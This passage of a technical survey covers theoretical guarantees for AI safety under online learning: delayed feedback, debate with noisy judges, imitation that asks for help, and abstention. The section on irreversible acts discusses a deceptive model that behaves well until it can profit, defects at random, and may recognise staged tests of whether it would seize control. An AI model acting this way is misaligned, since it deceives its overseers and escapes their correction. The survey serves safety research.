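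A bound on total mistakes doesn't rule out a run of mistakes after a period of good performance. If a system has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound permits, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. Christiano concedes this too. To rule out such a run, a developer would have to find every possible mistake during training, which he considers extremely infeasible. He wants only good average performance, so feedback has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

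People may supply that feedback slowly. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and reviewers need a day to judge them, k is 100,000. Christiano's bound then becomes informative only after ten billion decisions, or about 270 years. The version for convex losses gives a much better limit of 0.1ρ per decision after 100 days. In either case, the system can do up to 100,000ρ of damage before the first correction arrives.

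### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, find that debate can be unusually sensitive to wrong verdicts. They treat debate as an online learning problem in which the debaters see only the verdict, not the correct answer, and have to learn how the judge decides.

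In one of their examples, the correct answer is either always "yes" or always "no", and four debates are possible about each question. Exactly one of the four misleads the judge, but the debaters don't know which. If the judge otherwise makes no errors, the debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. But if the verdict is also wrong in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, it is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4, or one half, and the debaters learn nothing from it. Over 300 rounds, 100 of them faulty, they make 150 mistakes on average. If fewer than a third were faulty, most verdicts would still be right and the errors would average out, as Buhl and colleagues expect.

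Lechner and colleagues also prove a more general result. For every d, there is a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes when the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts (k is no longer the delay) can force on the order of kd mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where d is the Littlestone dimension, k wrong labels lead to only about k + √(kd) + d mistakes, ignoring constants. For d = 10 and k = 100, that is about 140 mistakes, compared with on the order of 1,000 for debate.

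Having the debaters oppose each other can also slow learning. In another example, debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides make at most one mistake, while opponents who each minimise their own regret can be wrong half the time indefinitely. The debate safety case relies on opposition to expose false answers, so a developer couldn't simply replace it with cooperation.

### One irreversible act

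Continued training corrects a system after it makes a mistake, so it doesn't help if that mistake is irreparable. Even with k = 1, Christiano's bound for a million decisions is 1,000ρ, which allows a thousand of the worst possible disasters.

A deceptive model behaves well only until it can profit from doing otherwise. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thinks continued training doesn't make such a model less likely to arise but may make it harder for the model to turn against its developers, because they can modify it sooner. An early attempt that caused only reparable damage would also serve as a warning. But a deceptive model could defect at random. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something irreversible at each decision, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a million decisions.

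Hubinger also considers i.i.d. conditions extremely hard to achieve for such a model. At some point it will move from situations where it can't profit from defecting to situations where it can. A developer can't safely prepare for this by giving the model a real opportunity to seize control, and a staged opportunity helps only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. He still thinks worst-case guarantees are possible, by combining tools for inspecting a model's internals with training against descriptions of dangerous situations.

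No learner can deal with irreversible acts by trial and error alone. Suppose one of two unfamiliar buttons leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and solve it by letting the learner ask someone who knows.

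### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

DAgger also relied on an expert's advice, but each run started afresh, so a crash spoiled only that one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows no restarts. Its imitator has a list of possible models of a human demonstrator, each with a starting weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.

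At each step, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose two models are still plausible. One gives the demonstrator a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and the other gives 50% for each. The imitator then turns left with probability 50% and right with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks the demonstrator to choose. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

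A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. Let w be the true model's starting weight. The probability that the true model ever drops out is then at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if there are A possible actions, the cubes of all the query probabilities add up, on average, to at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³,

however long the imitator runs. The queries may never stop completely, but they have to become rarer.

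In an example of the method, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent's choices, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per simulation, or on roughly 4% of restaurant requests, and no client left.

We could not have predicted so few queries from the theorems alone. With equal starting weights, the chance of losing the true model is at most about one in 190 million. But the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is uninformative because the sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the imitator. With the example's numbers, this result is informative only for events with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

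The guarantees also require the true demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. The developer has to estimate w to choose α well, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance for this.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe a learner that uses the distance between inputs to decide when to ask a mentor for help. In each round the learner either acts or asks the mentor, and every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

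They assume "local generalization", which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If two inputs are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lr, for some constant L. In a medical example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that unless the mentor's behaviour is restricted further, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the inputs are i.i.d. and the mentor would never cause one. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, that range is divided into 10,000 sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the others. With L = 1, each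 wrong action adds an average risk of 0.0025%. A learner that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. For inputs that an adversary can't aim precisely, finite VC dimension is enough. The algorithm combines two rules. It runs exponential weights on the policies in the class, updated by random queries to the mentor, which limits the number of wrong actions. It also asks whenever the current input is further than a distance ε from every earlier input on which it saw the mentor take the action it is about to take. This limits the extra risk from a wrong action to Lε, so

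total extra risk ≤ Lε × (expected number of wrong actions).

As the number of rounds T grows, the learner can reduce ε faster than the number of wrong actions increases. The total extra risk over all rounds then goes to zero, whereas an ordinary regret bound only guarantees that the average loss goes to zero.

The 2025 paper extends this to environments where actions have permanent effects. Like policy regret, its measure of regret compares the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. The learner can avoid Arora and colleagues' trap because the mentor can supply a safe action first. Both total regret and the number of queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe an input.

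For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two papers' formulas give these numbers of queries:

| Dimensions | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 learner would need about 10⁴⁴ rounds before it asked only 1% of the time. Its designers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that prior data could reduce the number of queries considerably.

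The learner also has to measure distances perfectly, which means detecting every unfamiliar input. If an opportunity to do irreversible harm resembles ordinary work, the learner won't ask the mentor for help. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so the mentor has to know what is safe in situations that are new to the learner. For a system that does research its developers can barely judge, such a mentor may not exist. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may then be better not to use AI for the task.

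### Abstaining when nobody can help

A learner without a mentor may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that either abstains or follows a fixed policy. Abstaining gives a reward of zero, while the policy gives a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on a typical input, and its reward can change only gradually with distance from that input. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what reward the policy would have given.

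If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. A cautious learner avoids this, but if every input is far from the typical one, it has no safe way to find out whether acting would be good. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero in that case. Their algorithm acts only on inputs within a limited distance of the typical one, and stops acting where its experience shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero, but the proof requires inputs to be drawn i.i.d. from a fixed distribution.
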